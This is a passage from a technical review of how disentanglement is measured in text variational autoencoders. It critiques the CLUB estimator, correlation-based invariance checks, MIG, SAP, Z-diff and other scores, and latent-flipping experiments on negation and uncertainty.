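2. The approximation network learns to predict one space's values from the other's.
3. The network scores real and shuffled pairs, which gives the CLUB estimate.
4. The encoder adjusts its latent values to lower that estimate.

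Step 4 changes the relation between the spaces, so the network must relearn it at the next step. *Improving Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Cheng, Min and colleagues, 2020) used the same procedure earlier to separate a sentence's style from its content. The network predicted style from content rather than the reverse, because the style space had fewer dimensions and was therefore easier to predict.

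CLUB is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on MI when it uses an approximation network. Cheng, Hao and colleagues prove that it remains one as long as the network's version of the joint distribution is closer to the real one than to a distribution in which the spaces are independent. If that condition fails but the network is still accurate to within a small ε, the estimate is within ε of the true MI. Neither result helps when the network is poor. For example, a network that ignores zₙ gives real and shuffled pairs the same average score, so its estimate is zero however dependent the spaces are. A low MIN loss is therefore no better evidence that the spaces are separate than an adversary's failure is.

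Cheng, Hao and colleagues also tested the estimate on simulated 20-dimensional data, where they could calculate the true MI. CLUB had the lowest bias of the methods they compared. But the true values ranged from 2 to 10 nats, and the data were normally distributed or a simple transformation of normal data. A negation label carries only half a nat of information in total, so these simulations are weak evidence of how well CLUB measures the last few hundredths of a nat between two spaces.

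In the 2022 study, MIN was the hardest objective to tune. Vasilakes and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.01, against 1 for the supervised and adversarial objectives. Other weights also worked for those two, but the model was "quite sensitive to even small changes" in the MIN weight and in the approximation network's learning rate. This makes sense because an approximation network that learns too slowly leaves the encoder training on out-of-date estimates. The bound also rises very steeply when two spaces are strongly dependent (as in the example with r = 0.99), so one bad batch can dominate an update. Finally, the encoder can satisfy MIN by making a space constant, since a constant has no MI with anything, so too much weight on MIN works against the supervised objective.

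This sensitivity makes it hard to rank the objectives, because a small difference in performance between MIN and the adversarial objective may come from the tuning.

### Correlation between the spaces

Vasilakes and colleagues measured invariance with Pearson's correlation coefficient,

r = cov(zₙ, zᵤ) / (σₙ σᵤ),

calculated on values drawn from the latent distributions. It ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of values follow a straight line. The table gives the correlation between the negation and uncertainty spaces.

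| Training objective | SFU+Amazon | SFU+Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 0.706 | 0.090 |
| INF | 0.200 | 0.135 |
| INF + ADV | 0.193 | 0.164 |
| INF + MIN | 0.129 | 0.110 |
| All three | 0.159 | 0.123 |

On Amazon, the correlation falls from 0.706 to 0.200 with supervision and to 0.159 with all three objectives, which the study presents as evidence of invariance. On Yelp, the correlation does not improve. It is lowest for the plain VAE, and every training objective raises it, though the differences are small given a standard error of about 0.02 on 3,118 sentences.

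On both datasets, the plain VAE's negation and uncertainty spaces contain almost no information about either label. The two spaces encode much the same thing on Amazon, where their correlation is 0.706, but not on Yelp, where it is 0.090. Neither value shows whether the model separated negation from uncertainty. Two dimensions of pure noise would have a correlation of zero, so a low correlation is only meaningful when both spaces predict their own labels well.

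Comparisons among the supervised models are fairer. MIN gives the lowest correlation on both datasets, as expected, since it is the only objective that targets dependence between the spaces. The adversarial objective barely changes the correlation on Amazon and raises it on Yelp. Some of the remaining correlation may come from the reviews rather than the encoder. The supervised model's MI values are compatible with a correlation of up to about 0.17 between the labels, and spaces that captured the labels accurately would reproduce most of it.

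Correlation also misses any dependence that doesn't follow a line. If the uncertainty value were always the square of the negation value, and negation values were spread evenly around zero, the negation value would determine the uncertainty value completely, yet r would be zero. Since both spaces have only one dimension, a nearest-neighbour estimate of the MI between them would be a practical alternative. For all three spaces together, the corresponding quantity is the total correlation,

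TC = KL[q(zₙ, zᵤ, z꜀) ‖ q(zₙ) q(zᵤ) q(z꜀)],

which is zero only if the spaces are independent. Chen and colleagues show that the ordinary KL term of a VAE already contains a total correlation, between its individual dimensions. In their image experiments, models with less of it tended to have a higher MIG. The 2022 study's small KL weights give this term little influence, and with 62 content dimensions the total correlation would be hard to estimate afterwards.

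### Averages that cancel out

For the content space, Vasilakes and colleagues correlated the negation value with each of the 62 content dimensions and reported the mean and standard deviation. On Amazon, the means range from 0.001 to 0.008. With supervision alone, the mean is 0.002 and the standard deviation is 0.098. The mean can be that close to zero with such a large spread only if positive and negative correlations cancelled out.

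The sign of a correlation with a latent dimension has no meaning, because an encoder could reverse the sign of any content dimension and a decoder that reversed it back would produce the same sentences. If the negation value had correlations of 0.7 and −0.7 with two content dimensions that were uncorrelated with each other, the mean correlation would be zero, even though the two dimensions would together explain 98% of the variance in the negation value.

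Squaring the correlations before adding them avoids the cancellation. If the content dimensions were uncorrelated with one another, the sum would be the share of variance in the negation value that a linear regression on the content space could explain. The published means and standard deviations are enough to calculate it:

| Training objective | Mean r, negation and content | Standard deviation | Sum of squared correlations |
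|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 0.008 | 0.053 | 0.18 |
| INF | 0.002 | 0.098 | 0.60 |
| INF + ADV | 0.007 | 0.076 | 0.36 |
| INF + MIN | 0.008 | 0.058 | 0.21 |
| All three | 0.001 | 0.043 | 0.11 |

The 0.60 is probably too high as a share of variance, because overlapping content dimensions would count the same information more than once. The leakage probe on that space is also less accurate than such a strong relation would suggest. The order of the supervised models is still informative. The additional objectives considerably reduce the linear relation between negation and content, MIN more than the adversarial objective, but the reported means do not show this.

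### Invariance needs pairs of sentences

Even a perfect measure of dependence would not measure invariance, because it compares different sentences that differ in many ways. Correlated labels can make invariant spaces look dependent. Correlation can also be zero when the spaces are not invariant. Suppose one sentence in five is negated, and adding "might" raises the negation value by 0.4 in negated sentences but lowers it by 0.1 in all the others. If the two labels are independent, the changes average out to zero (0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.1), and the negation value is uncorrelated with uncertainty even though adding "might" changes it in every sentence.

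A direct test would use pairs of sentences that differ in one factor, such as "Trees do not have leaves" and "Trees might not have leaves". For each pair, the encoder gives two mean negation values, μₙ(x) and μₙ(x′), and the score is

average |μₙ(x′) − μₙ(x)| / |average μₙ for negated sentences − average μₙ for the others|.

The score is 0 if changing a sentence's uncertainty has no effect on its negation value, and 1 if it moves that value as far as negating the sentence typically would. Using the encoder's means keeps sampling noise out of the comparison. With a standard deviation of 0.5, two draws for the same sentence would typically differ by 0.7.

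The two sentences in a pair should have the same number of words, because the model's content space strongly encodes length. Replacing "do" with "might" meets this condition. Adding "not" to "Trees might have leaves" makes the sentence longer, so a change in the content vector could reflect length instead of negation. Pairs such as "Trees might always have leaves" and "Trees might never have leaves" avoid this problem. A natural baseline for the content space is the distance between the content vectors of two unrelated sentences of equal length. If swapping "always" for "never" moves the content vector almost that far, the content space is not invariant to negation, even if its average correlation with the negation space is low.

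## Scores that examine one latent dimension at a time

The 2022 model reserves a space for negation, so a tester knows where to look for it. In a model trained without labels, such as a plain VAE with eight latent dimensions, negation could end up in the third dimension, in several at once, or nowhere. Researchers must then work out which dimensions hold which factors before they can judge the separation. The mutual information gap (MIG) is one way to do this. Most of the alternatives come from image research and measure different things.

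In *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, Ridgeway and Mozer (2018) use nearly the same three properties as Eastwood and Williams but call them modularity (disentanglement in the narrower sense), compactness (completeness) and explicitness (informativeness, with a simple predictor). A model that stores negation twice, in dimensions that hold nothing else, is modular but not compact. The reverse is true of a model that stores negation and uncertainty together in one dimension.

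Ridgeway and Mozer don't think compactness should be part of the definition. Some factors, such as angles, are easier to use when spread over two dimensions. Training may also get stuck if only one minimal code is acceptable, whereas redundancy allows many equivalent solutions.

### Holding one factor fixed

Z-diff, which was introduced with the β-VAE, looks for dimensions that stay the same when a factor does. For sentences, it works as follows:

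1. Pick a factor, such as negation, and draw pairs of sentences that have the same value for it but otherwise vary at random.
2. Encode both sentences in each pair and take the absolute difference on every latent dimension.
3. Average the differences over the pairs, typically 64 of them. This gives one training example, labelled with the factor that was fixed.
4. Repeat for many choices of factor, then train a linear classifier to predict the fixed factor from the averages.

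The score is the classifier's accuracy. If one dimension holds negation, its average difference is near zero whenever negation is fixed, which makes the classifier's task easy.

The classifier can also succeed by elimination. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) describes a β-VAE, trained on simple shapes, that encoded horizontal position, vertical position and size but not orientation. It still scored 100%, because the classifier could predict "orientation" whenever the other three all varied. The 2022 data have only two labelled factors, so a model that encoded negation but did not encode uncertainty at all could get a perfect Z-diff score.

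Kim and Mnih's replacement, Z-min-var, uses batches of inputs that share one factor value. It divides each latent dimension by its standard deviation over the full data, then finds the dimension that varies least within each batch. After many batches, it matches each dimension to the factor that was fixed most often when that dimension varied least. The score is the accuracy of this majority vote. The version in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* first drops dimensions whose variance is below 0.05. If only the negation dimension remained in the example above, it would be selected for every batch, and the accuracy would be 50%.

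Z-diff and Z-min-var do not reliably detect when a dimension mixes factors. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) built representations by hand and gradually blended each factor into a neighbouring dimension. Even when every dimension held equal parts of two factors, Z-diff was perfect and Z-min-var was too high. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) gives an example of the opposite error, in which both scores penalize a representation that meets one of the paper's conditions for disentanglement.

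### Comparing what each dimension predicts

The separated attribute predictability score (SAP) fits a separate predictor for every pair of factor and dimension. For each factor, it subtracts the second-best dimension's score from the best dimension's score, then averages these gaps over the factors. Carbonneau and colleagues describe the predictor as a linear regression for continuous factors and a decision tree, scored by balanced accuracy, for categorical ones. Like MIG, SAP is low if two dimensions hold the same factor. It is also low if no dimension predicts the factor well. For a yes-or-no label, even a useless dimension has a balanced accuracy of about 0.5, so SAP can hardly exceed 0.5.

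Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score starts from a dimension and compares factors. If f* is the factor that dimension z has the most mutual information (MI) with, and M is the number of factors, then

modularity(z) = 1 − Σ I(z; f)² / [(M − 1) I(z; f*)²],

where the sum covers all factors except f*. A dimension scores 1 if it has information about only one factor and 0 if it has the same amount about all of them. The overall score is the average over dimensions.

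The formula contains only ratios, so modularity does not depend on how much information a space holds. In the 2022 study, the plain VAE's uncertainty space has 0.022 nats of information about uncertainty and 0.011 about negation. Its modularity is 1 − (0.011 / 0.022)² = 0.75, although the space holds only 5% of the information needed to determine the uncertainty label. Ridgeway and Mozer therefore also report explicitness, which they measure with logistic regressions on the whole representation.

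Eastwood and Williams keep the three properties apart. Besides the prediction error, which gives informativeness, they record how important each dimension is to the predictor for each factor. With a linear predictor, the importances are the sizes of its weights. With a random forest, they reflect how much each dimension's splits help to separate the classes. If p_f is the share of a dimension's total importance that belongs to factor f, its disentanglement score is

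D = 1 + Σ p_f log_M p_f.

For example, a dimension whose importance is 90% for negation and 10% for uncertainty scores 0.53. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to more important dimensions. Completeness uses the same formula with the roles of dimensions and factors reversed, and measures how one factor's importance is spread over the dimensions.

### Two ideal representations with very different scores

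In *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text*, Lan Zhang, Victor Prokhorov and Ehsan Shareghi (2021) tested six scores on representations they knew were perfectly modular. Each toy sentence had four letters, each with a number from 1 to 20, such as "A9 B17 C13 D3". Each letter was one factor. They skipped the encoder and assigned the latent values by hand, first with one dimension per letter and then with two.

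| Score (out of 100) | Property it mainly measures | One dimension per factor | Two dimensions per factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-diff | Modularity, loosely | 100 | 100 |
| Z-min-var | Modularity, loosely | 100 | 100 |
| Modularity score | Modularity | 100 | 100 |
| MIG | Compactness | 81.05 | 5.73 |
| Eastwood–Williams | Modularity, in a separate score | 66.47 | 63.45 |
| SAP | Compactness and explicitness | 4.68 | 3.98 |

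MIG falls from 81.05 to 5.73 when each factor has two dimensions, even though both representations separate the factors perfectly. The second most informative dimension then has almost as much information about the factor as the most informative one, so there is hardly any gap between them.

The other low scores seem to come from how the researchers calculated them. They computed MIG by sorting each dimension into 20 equal bins. When 20 random values fall into 20 bins, some share a bin by chance, so the bins preserve only about 82% of the factor's entropy on average. This accounts for almost all of the missing 19 points in the first MIG score. For SAP, they used a linear classifier, which is bad at telling 20 categories apart along a single line. A decision tree would have separated them easily.

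The Eastwood–Williams score also depends on its settings. Carbonneau and colleagues used random forests on a similar test and got the full modularity score of 1.0, whether each factor had two identical copies or four. Completeness fell from 0.7 with two copies to 0.4 with four, while MIG and SAP were 0 both times. They warn that a poorly tuned forest overfits and underestimates both modularity and compactness. Poor tuning could explain the scores of 66.47 and 63.45, but the pseudocode in *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text* also appears to swap the formulas for disentanglement and completeness, so it is unclear which property each score measures.

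The paper also says that Z-min-var chooses the dimension with the largest variance, whereas Kim and Mnih choose the one with the smallest. On the four-dimensional toy representation, choosing the largest would give an accuracy of only about one third. The reported accuracy of 100 suggests that the code correctly chose the smallest.

### Unsupervised models on artificial sentences

The same researchers then evaluated trained models on two artificial datasets. YNOC has four factors (year, name, occupation and city) and three templates, one of which is "in [year], [name] was a/an [occupation] in [city]". Combining 10 years, 40 names, 20 occupations and 30 cities with the three templates gives 720,000 sentences. POS is harder. Its factors are parts of speech, each with at most five possible words, and not every factor appears in every sentence. Its 2.9 million sentences follow 16 simple and 279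 complex structures. The sentences are grammatical patterns rather than plausible statements. Neither dataset includes negation or uncertainty as a factor.

They compared nine configurations, all with LSTM encoders and decoders and no labels:

- a plain autoencoder and a plain VAE;
- β-VAEs with three weights on the KL term, all below 1 to avoid posterior collapse;
- two versions of CCI-VAE, which pulls the KL term towards a chosen target value;
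- two versions of MAT-VAE, which adds a penalty meant to make the representation sparse, with most values near zero.

Each configuration was trained five times. Average scores differed little between configurations, and individual scores varied a lot between runs, so no model was clearly best. Across the six scores, each dataset has 18 top-three places. The sparser MAT-VAE had seven on YNOC but only one on POS, where the plain autoencoder had three.

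The plain VAE also took three places on POS, although it had collapsed. Its KL term was 0.01, and on average only 0.2 of its eight dimensions were active (varied noticeably in value between sentences). It had almost nothing to separate, so its high rankings are a reason to doubt the scores. On YNOC, the β-VAEs averaged between 1.0 and 1.2 active dimensions for four factors, too few to give each factor its own.

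Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi suggest trying Z-diff first for text because it agreed best with the other scores overall. This agreement is weak support, because Z-diff can give a perfect score to a model that ignores a factor, and some of the scores it agrees with have similar flaws.

### Why labels matter

Variation between runs had already made comparisons between methods unreliable on images. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) trained more than 12,000 models, using six unsupervised methods, six settings per method, seven datasets and 50 random seeds per combination. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and method and setting together explained 59%. The rest was due to the seed, which often led a model with a bad setting to score higher than one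 with a good setting.

They also could not find a way to pick the good runs without labels. Settings chosen for their score on one dataset did at least as well as randomly chosen settings 80.7% of the time when the dataset and score stayed the same and only the seed changed. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the score also changed.

Locatello and colleagues also prove that unlabelled data alone cannot identify the factors. Suppose z₁ controls negation, z₂ controls uncertainty, and both are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mixtures

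z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and z₂′ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

are also independent Gaussians with the same mean and standard deviation. A decoder that receives the mixtures and undoes the mixing first will produce exactly the same sentences with the same probabilities. However much text a researcher collects, it cannot show which version is right, even though changing z₁′ alters both negation and uncertainty. Something else has to decide between them, either labels or assumptions built into the model and data. The 2022 study uses labels for its two small spaces.

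They also found that stronger regularisation generally made sampled latent values less dependent on one another but made the encoder's means more dependent. Vasilakes and colleagues calculated their correlations from sampled values, so the means might be more strongly related than the samples were.

The choice of score also affects which model looks best. In the large study, all the scores except modularity correlated with one another, but the strength of the correlation depended on the dataset. When Carbonneau and colleagues ranked 36 β-VAEs on two image datasets, some pairs of scores agreed only weakly, and others ranked the models in nearly opposite orders.

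### Discrete latent variables

In *Disentangling Generative Factors in Natural Language with Discrete Variational Autoencoders*, Mercatali and Freitas argue that Gaussian latent variables are a poor match for text. A sentence is either negated or not, and its tense is past, present or future, so most values on a continuous scale have no natural meaning. Their model, DCTC, gives each factor a discrete variable instead.

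Choosing one of several categories is a jump, and training cannot follow a gradient through it. DCTC uses a smooth approximation, the Gumbel-Softmax:

yᵢ = exp[(ln πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ] / Σⱼ exp[(ln πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ].

Here πᵢ is the encoder's probability for category i, gᵢ is random noise, and τ is a temperature. As τ approaches zero, one yᵢ approaches 1 and the others approach 0. The training objective also controls the total correlation between the variables.

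Mercatali and Freitas compared DCTC with eight other models on the template dataset dSentences, which has nine factors, and on Yelp reviews, where a parser labelled five factors. The table shows DCTC and four of the others. JointVAE combines discrete and continuous variables, and VQ-VAE uses discrete variables but does not encourage them to separate the factors.

| Model | MIG, dSentences | Z-min-var, dSentences | Z-diff, dSentences | MIG, Yelp | Z-min-var, Yelp | Z-diff, Yelp |
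|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCTC | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| JointVAE | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| FactorVAE | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

DCTC had the best MIG and Z-min-var on both datasets, but FactorVAE had a slightly higher Z-diff on dSentences, as did JointVAE on Yelp. The paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between runs, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. The MIG differences are much larger. On dSentences, FactorVAE's MIG is less than half of DCTC's, although it matches DCTC on Z-diff and nearly matches it on Z-min-var. FactorVAE may be spreading factors over several dimensions, which only MIG penalises. DCTC's advantage may therefore be mostly that it uses fewer dimensions per factor. VQ-VAE's low scores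 show that making the variables discrete is not enough to separate the factors.

Mercatali and Freitas also gave DCTC information that the continuous models could not use: the number of factors and the number of values each one had, from two for negation to 1,100 for the verb–object pair. A variable with two values can fully encode only one evenly split yes-or-no factor, so the sizes alone discourage mixing factors. They present this as an advantage because linguists know these numbers in advance. That is reasonable for negation and tense, but nobody knows how many values "content" has. A fairer test of discreteness would give DCTC variables of the wrong sizes and measure how much of its lead remained.

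Shi (2026), in *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*, reports a related problem in image models with continuous latent variables. Discrete factors with few values, such as shape and size, tended to share one latent variable, while continuous factors such as position could spread over several. Shi did not test text, but if the same happens there, an unsupervised model would be likely to merge negation and uncertainty, because each has only two values.

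### Scores that need fewer assumptions

All the scores above except explicitness and informativeness depend on the choice of axes. Rotating a perfectly separated representation leaves each factor with its own direction, but most of these directions now combine several dimensions, so these scores fall.

In *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions*, Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025) find a direction for each factor, then calculate MIG along those directions. To find a direction, they fix one factor, let the others vary, and use principal component analysis to identify the direction in which the encodings vary least. They repeat this many times and combine the results into one direction per factor. On one image dataset, this raised the AVAE model's MIG from 0.08 to 0.67, averaged over ten seeds. On another, β-TCVAE's MIG fell from 0.20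 to 0.18, so the method doesn't raise every score.

Saha and colleagues tested the method only on two image datasets, using as many latent dimensions as factors. The method also requires labels. In a 62-dimensional content space with two labelled factors, the direction of least variance might be one that the encoder hardly uses. Anyone applying the method to text would need to remove such directions first, or compare the variance within a batch with the variance over the full data, as Z-min-var does.

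Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, do without factor labels altogether. In the main version of their method, they vary one latent dimension at a time, decode the results, and record how much each output feature changes. This gives every dimension k a profile Aₖ with one number per feature. Their latent space separation index (LSSI) is based on how little the profiles overlap:

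Σ ‖|Aₖ| − |Aⱼ|‖₁ / Σ (‖Aₖ‖₁ + ‖Aⱼ‖₁),

where both sums run over all pairs of dimensions and ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute values. Two dimensions that affect entirely different features score 1, and two with identical profiles score 0. Two further multipliers lower the index if the dimensions leave many features unexplained or if one dimension does most of the work.

Lang and colleagues report that LSSI rises and falls consistently with Z-diff and Z-min-var on simulated data with known factors, but their tables show looser agreement. On the smaller simulated dataset, β-VAE has the lowest LSSI (0.366) and a Z-diff of 0.90, while DIP-VAE-I has a higher LSSI (0.633) but a lower Z-diff (0.84). On a dataset of celebrity faces, the best model's LSSI is only 0.116, even though Lang and colleagues can identify dimensions for hair, lighting and head position. Different factors can affect the same pixels,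 so low overlap between features is not the same as separation between factors.

Lang and colleagues tested tabular data and images but not text, where it is less obvious what the output features should be. If the output features were words, an ideal negation dimension would affect "not" but also "do" and the form of the verb, which tense also affects. This overlap would lower the model's LSSI score. A content space whose dimensions jointly determine the same nouns would also score low.

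### Choosing a score for a content space

Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi left meaning out of their artificial datasets because it would probably involve several dimensions at once, and they thought this would first require new scores for groups of dimensions. The 62-dimensional content space of the 2022 model raises the same problem. MIG, SAP and completeness are unsuitable when calculated one dimension at a time, because they give a model a lower score for spreading content across the space meant to hold it. Vasilakes and colleagues avoid this by treating each space as a single variable when they calculate MIG, although estimates of mutual information for 62 dimensions are unreliable.

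The modularity score doesn't penalise a factor for being spread over several dimensions, but it can be misleading when some factors are unlabelled. Carbonneau and colleagues calculated it for a perfect representation of eight factors and found that the score fell when they measured only some of the factors. In the 2022 model, most of the 64 dimensions encode unlabelled content. The score is an average over dimensions, so it would mostly reflect the tiny amounts of information that these dimensions contain about negation and uncertainty.

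The Eastwood–Williams scores are easier to adapt. Carbonneau and colleagues consider the random-forest version the best overall, partly because its weighting gives little influence to dimensions irrelevant to the measured factors. For the 2022 model, one could add up the importances within each space before applying the formulas, so that content counts as one unit with 62 parts. Small errors would also add up over those parts, so one would need to repeat the calculation on shuffled labels as a baseline.

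Forests split on one dimension at a time, which is a drawback here. No labels fix the axes of the content space, so two training runs could encode the same content in differently rotated forms, and a forest might score higher on one than the other. Probes that combine all 62 dimensions, such as logistic regression or a neural network, are much less sensitive to rotation.

Researchers need a label for some part of the content before any score can show that the content space holds content. The SFU reviews are already sorted by product category, which could serve as a crude first label. Predicting the category well and negation poorly from the content space would be better evidence of separation than low leakage alone, since a space that encodes nothing would also have low leakage.

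## Testing separation by changing and decoding the latent values

A probe can show that a latent space contains information about negation, but not that the decoder uses it. Bosc and Vincent (2020), in *Do sequence-to-sequence VAEs learn global features of sentences?*, give an extreme example. They trained a VAE on Yelp reviews, and its KL term was close to zero, but a classifier could still predict each review's sentiment from the encoder's means with an F1 of 81.5%. From sampled latent values, the classifier did no better than chance. The decoder receives only sampled values during training, so it could not have learned to use the sentiment information in the means.

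Controlled rewriting, such as changing the negation value to negate a sentence without altering anything else, depends on the decoder. Felhi explains that such edits can work in a VAE because the KL term keeps the encodings in a region from which the decoder learns to produce well-formed sentences. This effect is weaker in the 2022 model because its KL weights are small. An edited vector may also combine a negation value with content that never appeared with it in training.

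### Encoding the reconstruction

Vasilakes and colleagues began with a test that leaves the latent values alone:

1. Encode a test sentence and decode the result into a reconstruction.
2. Encode the reconstruction.
3. Predict negation and uncertainty from the new latent values.
4. Compare the predictions with the original sentence's labels.

The table gives the F1 scores for the supervised model (INF) and the model with all three objectives, with predictions from the original sentences for comparison.

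| Factor and test set | INF, original | INF, reconstruction | All three, original | All three, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, SFU+Amazon | 0.967 | 0.830 | 0.967 | 0.914 |
| Uncertainty, SFU+Amazon | 0.960 | 0.789 | 0.975 | 0.893 |
| Negation, SFU+Yelp | 0.950 | 0.908 | 0.951 | 0.924 |
| Uncertainty, SFU+Yelp | 0.965 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.912 |

Vasilakes and colleagues suggest that better disentanglement made the reconstructions more consistent. The improvement is large on Amazon but under 0.02 on Yelp. The published precision and recall, combined with the label shares, show where the Amazon improvement comes from:

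| Reconstructions on SFU+Amazon | INF | All three |
|---|---|---|
| Negated sentences that stay negated | 79% | 85% |
| Other sentences that become negated | 9% | 3% |
| Uncertain sentences that stay uncertain | 73% | 74% |
| Other sentences that become uncertain | 9% | 1% |

The extra objectives mostly stop the decoder from adding cues that were not in the input. They hardly help it keep uncertainty that was in the input, and about a quarter of uncertain sentences still lose it even when the latent values are unchanged.

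The study equates this re-encoding test with the consistency condition of Shu and colleagues, but their condition is stricter because it resamples every latent value except negation. Re-encoding keeps the whole latent vector, so the decoder could pass the test by taking negation from the content space and ignoring the negation value.

### Measuring content and fluency

Because they had no content labels, Vasilakes and colleagues used self-BLEU to measure how much content survives reconstruction. Self-BLEU is the BLEU score of the output with the input sentence as the reference text. It measures the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the input, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the score if the output is shorter than the input.

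This measures shared wording, which is a poor substitute for shared content. Take "Trees might not have leaves" as the input. If the output is "Houses might not have leaves", the score is

(4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2)^¼ = 0.67.

The output "Trees do not have leaves" keeps the content and changes only the uncertainty, but it shares no four-word sequence with the input, so it scores 0 unless the software smooths the counts. In a real reconstruction, the full model turned "this is a second outlet there is one on the dash" into "this is a second computer there is one on the seatbelt", which would score above 0.5 even though both things the sentence was about have changed.

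The full model's average self-BLEU is 0.144 on the Amazon test set, compared with 0.522 on its training sentences. Most reconstructions of new sentences therefore share little wording with the input, and some of the shared words are probably function words.

For fluency, the study reports perplexity under the language model GPT-2:

PPL = exp[−(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | earlier words)],

where T is the number of tokens. Lower values mean that GPT-2 finds the text more predictable. The full model's reconstructions have a perplexity of 142 on the Amazon test set, and the supervised model's have 186.

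Vasilakes and colleagues conclude that MIN may make reconstructions worse, but their results are mixed. Models trained with MIN have lower self-BLEU on the training and development sentences, but on the test set they score about twice as high as the other supervised models (0.148 and 0.144, against 0.072 and 0.073). Their perplexity is better on all three sets. The supervised model's self-BLEU falls from 0.189 on the development set to 0.072 on the test set, while the plain VAE's hardly changes. Such a large drop between two similar sets looks odd, and Vasilakes and colleagues do not explain it.

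Differences in how closely the models reconstruct sentences may also help explain the re-encoding results. On Amazon, the full model reconstructs test sentences more closely than the supervised model does, so more of their cues should survive, regardless of how well the spaces are separated. On Yelp, the two models have similar self-BLEU (0.315 and 0.298) and similar re-encoding scores.

### Overwriting one latent value

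In the flipping test, Vasilakes and colleagues replaced a sentence's negation value with one that represents the opposite label, kept the other 63 values unchanged, and decoded the result. They then encoded the output and checked whether its predicted label had changed. They did the same for uncertainty. The table gives the success rates on SFU+Amazon.

| Change | INF | INF + ADV | INF + MIN | All three |
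|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add negation | 30% | 50% | 35% | 38% |
| Remove negation | 80% | 92% | 79% | 87% |
| Add uncertainty | 34% | 40% | 32% | 36% |
| Remove uncertainty | 85% | 88% | 80% | 86% |

Every model is much better at removing a property than at adding one. Most test sentences are neither negated nor uncertain, so most flips are additions. The full model succeeds in about 48% of negation flips and 44% of uncertainty flips when its success rates for adding and removing are weighted by the label shares.

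Some of the removals would have happened without flipping, because the full model loses negation in about 15% of negated sentences and uncertainty in about 26% of uncertain ones during ordinary reconstruction. Flipping raises these rates to 87% and 86%. It also raises the rate of added negation from 3% to 38% and of added uncertainty from 1% to 36%. The decoder therefore uses both small spaces, which no probe could have shown, but it often fails to make the intended change.

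The full model has the better mutual information gap, but the model trained with INF and ADV has the highest success rate in all four rows, so a better separation score did not bring better control here. However, the INF and ADV model also has half the full model's self-BLEU on the test set, and a decoder that keeps less of the input may insert a cue more easily. The study does not report how much content the flipped sentences keep, so it is unclear which model rewrites better.

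The appendix also has a flipping table for the full model on SFU+Yelp. Its four figures are 38%, 87%, 36% and 86%, the same as on Amazon. Four results from different models and different reviews are very unlikely to match to the percentage point. This is probably a copying error, so the Yelp table should not count as a replication.

### Why adding a cue usually fails

Vasilakes and colleagues attribute the failures to sentence length, which a linear regression can predict from the full model's content space with an R² of 0.90. The typical prediction error is therefore about a third of the standard deviation of the lengths. If that standard deviation were three words, the typical error would be about one word, which is also how much adding "not" lengthens a sentence.

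The decoder seems to follow this stored length closely. In one published success, the researchers made "but we didn't use it on the other one" uncertain, and the decoder produced "but we would have use it on the other one". Both have ten tokens because the software splits "didn't" in two. The decoder fit the uncertainty cue into the same length by overwriting the negation. In a failed attempt to add negation, "it is light in weight and easy to clean" became "it is tight in light and easy to clean". The decoder changed two words and kept the length, but did not negate the sentence.

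Removing a cue is easier under this constraint because the decoder can replace it with any suitable word. If no word is suitable, the decoder may repeat one, as in a published output containing "fit fit".

Sentence length depends on negation as well as content. "Trees might have leaves" has four words and its negation has five, so a content space that fixes the length at four conflicts with a negation value that requires "not". The model is based on the assumption that content and negation can vary independently, but its content space specifies length, which negation normally changes.

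The explanation is plausible, but the regression shows only that the content space encodes length, not that length blocks the cue. Two other causes could also make negation harder to add than to remove. About 77% of the training sentences are not negated, so the decoder is biased toward producing sentences without negation. The content space also retains some information about negation, which could counteract the new value. The researchers' manual review of the outputs is better evidence for the length explanation than the regression, though they don't say how many sentences they reviewed.

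A direct test would change the stored length as well. If the regression predicts length as w·z꜀ + b, then

z꜀′ = z꜀ + w / ‖w‖²

raises the predicted length by exactly one token. If adding negation then succeeded far more often than 38% of the time, length would be the main obstacle. The same shift without the flip would show whether the extra space alone leads the decoder to insert cues.

### What text VAEs memorise

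Vasilakes and colleagues cite Bosc and Vincent, who had found that text VAEs tend to memorise length and first words instead of general properties such as topic. They compared a VAE's reconstruction loss at each word position with the loss of an ordinary LSTM language model, which has no latent vector. The relative improvement at position i is

max(r_LSTM(i) − r(i), 0) / r_LSTM(i),

where r(i) is the VAE's average loss at that position. With a target of 8 for the KL term, the loss was around 50% lower on the first tokens and towards the end of the sentence. The gains were small in the middle. Information about the end of a sentence is largely information about its length.

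Bosc and Vincent hypothesize that this happens because the first words are the hardest to predict early in training. They account for a large part of the error, so training pushes the encoder to store them. The model can lower its loss this way without learning anything about the review as a whole.

They tried several remedies. Encoder pretraining, which Vasilakes and colleagues mention for future work, was not the most effective. The table shows how often a reconstruction had the same length or the same first word as the original.

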